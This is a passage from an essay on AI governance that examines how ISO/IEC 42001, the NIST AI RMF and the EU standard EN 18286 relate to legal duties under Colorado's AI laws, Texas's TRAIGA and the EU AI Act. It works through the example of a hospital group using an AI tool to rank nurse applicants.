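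Kierce's contrast between reviews triggered by change and reviews set by the calendar goes too far in one respect. A triggered review depends on someone noticing the change, and slow changes are easy to miss. Doctors may check notes a little less carefully each month without any event that would prompt a review. A scheduled test that puts deliberate errors in the notes would catch this, so the hospital needs scheduled reviews as well as triggered ones.

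An auditor can test both at the next visit. The auditor could ask when the hospital learned of the April update, who decided whether it was significant, and whether anyone retested the tool before doctors relied on it again. If the hospital only discovered the update while preparing for the audit, its change process has failed, even if every scheduled review was on time.

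## Whether the standards carry over to legal duties

A hospital can pass its ISO/IEC 42001 audits and still break an AI law. To avoid this, Kierce advises companies to build one programme that can serve many laws. He argues that AI laws change often and differ from place to place, but share certain expectations: an inventory, transparency, accountability, risk assessment, human oversight and documentation. He therefore recommends building controls for these once and mapping each new law onto them.

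With mapping software like Trustible's, a hospital could in principle assess a hiring tool once and use the record as evidence under several laws and standards.

How useful the record is depends on how each law treats work done for a standard. Often the law and the standard have similar content, so the company can reuse its work, but following the standard has no legal effect. Some laws offer a *safe harbour*, a defence or favourable presumption for companies that meet stated conditions, which may include following a standard. EU law has a more formal arrangement, the *presumption of conformity*. If a product meets a standard that the EU has designated for a law, regulators must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise.

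### Colorado's short-lived safe harbour

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) named both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. The law required companies to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact caused by the use of AI. It covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, important decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters.

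Every company using such a system, except some small firms, had to run a risk management programme. The programme had to be reasonable given the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework, as well as the company's size, how it used the system and how sensitive the data was. A small clinic and a national employer could therefore follow the same standard equally closely and still face different expectations.

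The law also offered a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, so the attorney general would have had to prove a lack of reasonable care. To qualify, a company had to comply with everything in the law's section on users of high-risk AI, plus any rules the attorney general added. Besides the risk programme, that section required yearly impact assessments, notices to consumers, a public statement on the company's website and prompt reports of any discrimination the company discovered. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would have covered only part of this.

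The standards mattered most in a separate defence for companies that found and fixed their own violations. The company had to discover the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review. It also had to be "otherwise in compliance with" the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, or with another framework that the law accepted. A company relying on the two named standards therefore had to comply with both, although either would do as a model for its risk programme. The company also had the burden of proof. Proving compliance with the AI RMF would have been awkward, since NIST issues no certificate and lets organisations choose which outcomes to pursue.

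Probably no company has used this defence. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that the law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but a federal court blocked its enforcement that April. The attorney general also said he would not enforce it over the summer, according to *Colorado's AI Landscape* by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay the new law.

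The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), mentions neither standard. It removes the general duty of reasonable care, the risk programme, the impact assessment, the presumption and the defence based on frameworks. It keeps rules on notices, explanations, correcting personal data and human review. Companies will usually have 60 days to fix a violation after the attorney general notifies them, whether or not they follow a standard.

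Colorado's legislature removed the parts of the law closest to the two standards and kept the parts that deal directly with the person affected by a decision. This should worry anyone who aligned with NIST or ISO for legal protection in the state.

### Texas and the internal review

Texas still has a safe harbour that refers to NIST, but it is narrower than some summaries suggest. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (TRAIGA) took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its rules for private companies ban deliberate misuse, such as deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully.

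The defence is in section 552.105 of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025). A court may not hold a company liable for a violation that the company discovers through feedback from others, testing, following state agency guidelines, or an internal review. Only the internal review requires that the company "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risk.

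*Texas 89th Legislature*, a summary by the law firm Jackson Walker, instead presents substantial compliance with the Profile as a defence in its own right, which the statute's wording does not support. Even a company that followed the Profile closely would not have this defence if it first learned of its violation from the attorney general. If it found the violation by red-teaming its own system, it would have the defence without following any framework.

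The AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 would probably qualify as recognised frameworks, although the Texas law names neither. The law doesn't define "substantially complies". A company might point to an ISO certificate, but a court would still have to decide whether the certificate covered the tool in question.

The defence may rarely matter in discrimination cases. Texas requires proof of intent, and a disparate impact (a worse result for one group) is not enough by itself. Few internal reviews will uncover deliberate discrimination that the company didn't already know about, though a manager could secretly set a hiring tool to reject older applicants. The attorney general must also give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, and cannot sue if the company does so and documents it in time. The defence is more useful when a violation can't be fixed, since the penalty is then between $80,000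 and $200,000.

### The EU's own standard

The EU AI Act uses *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Such a standard takes legal effect when the EU publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, its record of laws. Under Article 40, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, an AI system that conforms to the standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, but only those the standard covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, public authorities then have the burden of disproving conformity.

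An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a company this presumption. It shows that the company has met an international standard, but Article 40 applies only to standards whose references the EU has published for the purpose. The certificate may still help a company persuade a regulator that it takes its duties seriously.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have produced a separate standard for quality management, EN 18286. Their *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard to support the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), the two bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal.

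EN 18286 is for organisations that provide AI systems, such as the developer of a hiring tool. It supports Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. A hospital that only buys the tool is a *deployer* under the Act and does not need one. Meeting the standard does not show that the tool ranks applicants accurately or that its training data was suitable. Other articles cover those questions. A developer with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can probably adapt many of its procedures, but it has to check them against EN 18286.

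The wording of Article 40 also leaves unclear whether the presumption covers Article 17. It grants the presumption for the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk AI, but Article 17 is in Section 3. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, refers to a presumption of conformity with both sections. That suggests Article 17 is covered, as does the Commission's decision to cite EN 18286.

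The Omnibus also changed the timetable. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre expected in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* that the high-risk provisions would apply after two or three years. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed those obligations (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). One reason was that the standards were late. Guides written before July 2026 give the old deadlines, so companies need to check the amended Act. Kierce described the Act as "around the corner" in March 2024, but its main rules for hiring tools do not yet apply.

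### One impact assessment, three laws

Suppose a private hospital group recruits nurses in Colorado, Texas and an EU country, using an AI tool that scores and ranks applicants for interview. Following ISO/IEC 42001, the group writes an impact assessment that records the tool's purpose, data, known faults, results for different groups of applicants, and the people who supervise it.

Colorado's new law covers the tool but does not require the assessment. The law exempts many health-care organisations from its main provisions, except when they make employment decisions. The ranking also matters, because the law would not apply in the same way if the tool only summarised applications for a recruiter, without a score or recommendation that influenced the outcome.

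The group can reuse facts from its assessment, such as the tool's version and the sources of personal data, when it writes to applicants. It must tell them about the tool before using it, and can do so with a prominent public notice. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must explain what part the tool played and how the applicant can ask for more information, correct personal data or seek a human review. The group must offer that review where commercially reasonable. The reviewer needs training and the authority to change the decision, and must look at the evidence rather than accept the score by default.

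The group owes these duties to each applicant, so assessing the tool does not fulfill them. If the tool contributes to 400 rejections, the group can rely on one assessment but has to send 400 explanations. It must also keep records for at least three years after each decision.

Texas's TRAIGA does not require private employers to assess a hiring tool or tell applicants about it. An assessment could still save time if the attorney general investigates, because he can request a description of the tool's purpose, data and outputs, along with performance measures, known limitations and safeguards. The impact assessment in Colorado's 2024 law covers much the same information, so a company that has prepared one could use it to answer much of a Texas request.

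However, these investigations start with a consumer's complaint, and TRAIGA's definition of a consumer excludes anyone acting in an employment context, so a rejected nurse may be unable to start one. By contrast, Texas requires health-care providers to tell patients when AI is used in their treatment. The hospital group therefore has to know what each tool is for in order to know which notice it owes, which supports Kierce's emphasis on use cases.

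In the EU, hiring is one of the main examples of high-risk AI, according to Estonia's standards body, EVS. The developer must meet the quality management duty, but the hospital group has its own duties. Some deployers, including public bodies, must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. If the group is one of them, its existing assessment would be a useful draft.

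The Omnibus explicitly supports this kind of reuse. Where a data protection impact assessment under EU privacy law already meets part of the duty, the deployer can refer to the relevant sections or copy them into its fundamental rights assessment, but it must still write the missing parts. Colorado's 2024 law similarly accepted an assessment made for another law if it was "reasonably similar in scope and effect". Both legislatures accepted Kierce's basic point that companies should not have to write the same thing twice. But neither rule would let the hospital group submit its ISO assessment unchanged and assume it was enough.

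### What shared controls can hide

One objection to Kierce's approach is that a shared control can make different legal duties look the same. Suppose the hospital group tests the tool and finds that it recommends 30% of male applicants for interview but only 20% of equally qualified women. Under Colorado's 2024 law, the group would have had to analyse this risk of discrimination and record what it did to reduce it. Under TRAIGA, the gap alone would not prove intent. Colorado's new law does not separately require the test, but the state's ordinary discrimination laws still apply, and any fault is divided between the developer and the hospital group.

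Software could accurately mark "bias test complete" beside all of these laws, and a manager might conclude that the group was equally safe in each place. But the legal meaning of the same test result varies from place to place, so someone has to record it separately.

Kierce argues that modular controls reduce the rework caused by differing laws. When a law changes, the company keeps the common parts of its programme and replaces only the parts that no longer fit. In Colorado, for example, a company that had prepared notices, data corrections and human reviews for the 2024 law can adapt them for 2027. The company no longer needs its risk programme to comply there, but can still use it to manage its tools. A company that had put everything into a single Colorado manual would have more work to do in separating the parts it could keep.

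Kierce has a good answer on cost but a weaker one on accuracy, because a company can only replace the right module if someone notices what has changed. The six expectations he lists as common are also less widely shared than they first appear. The EU's rules for high-risk AI cover most of them, as did Colorado's 2024 law. Colorado's new law requires transparency, records and, with limits, human review, but not an inventory or a risk assessment. For a private company's hiring tool, TRAIGA requires none of the six outright.

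A group working in all three places may still want a programme that covers the full list, since it will need most of those items for Europe. A company that hires only in Texas would be doing much of the work for reasons other than TRAIGA, possibly good ones, such as avoiding bad hires or meeting federal discrimination law.

Galisai (2026) suggests a similar division for European AI standards, with general standards setting out processes and evidence, and standards for each sector setting thresholds. The hospital group could likewise keep one assessment of the hiring tool and attach a page for each law, stating the legal test, the deadlines, who must receive a notice and which version of the law a lawyer last checked. The group would also need to check the Texas page whenever NIST revises the Generative AI Profile. Because the defence refers to the "most recent version", a change by NIST could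 alter the group's legal position without a vote in Texas.
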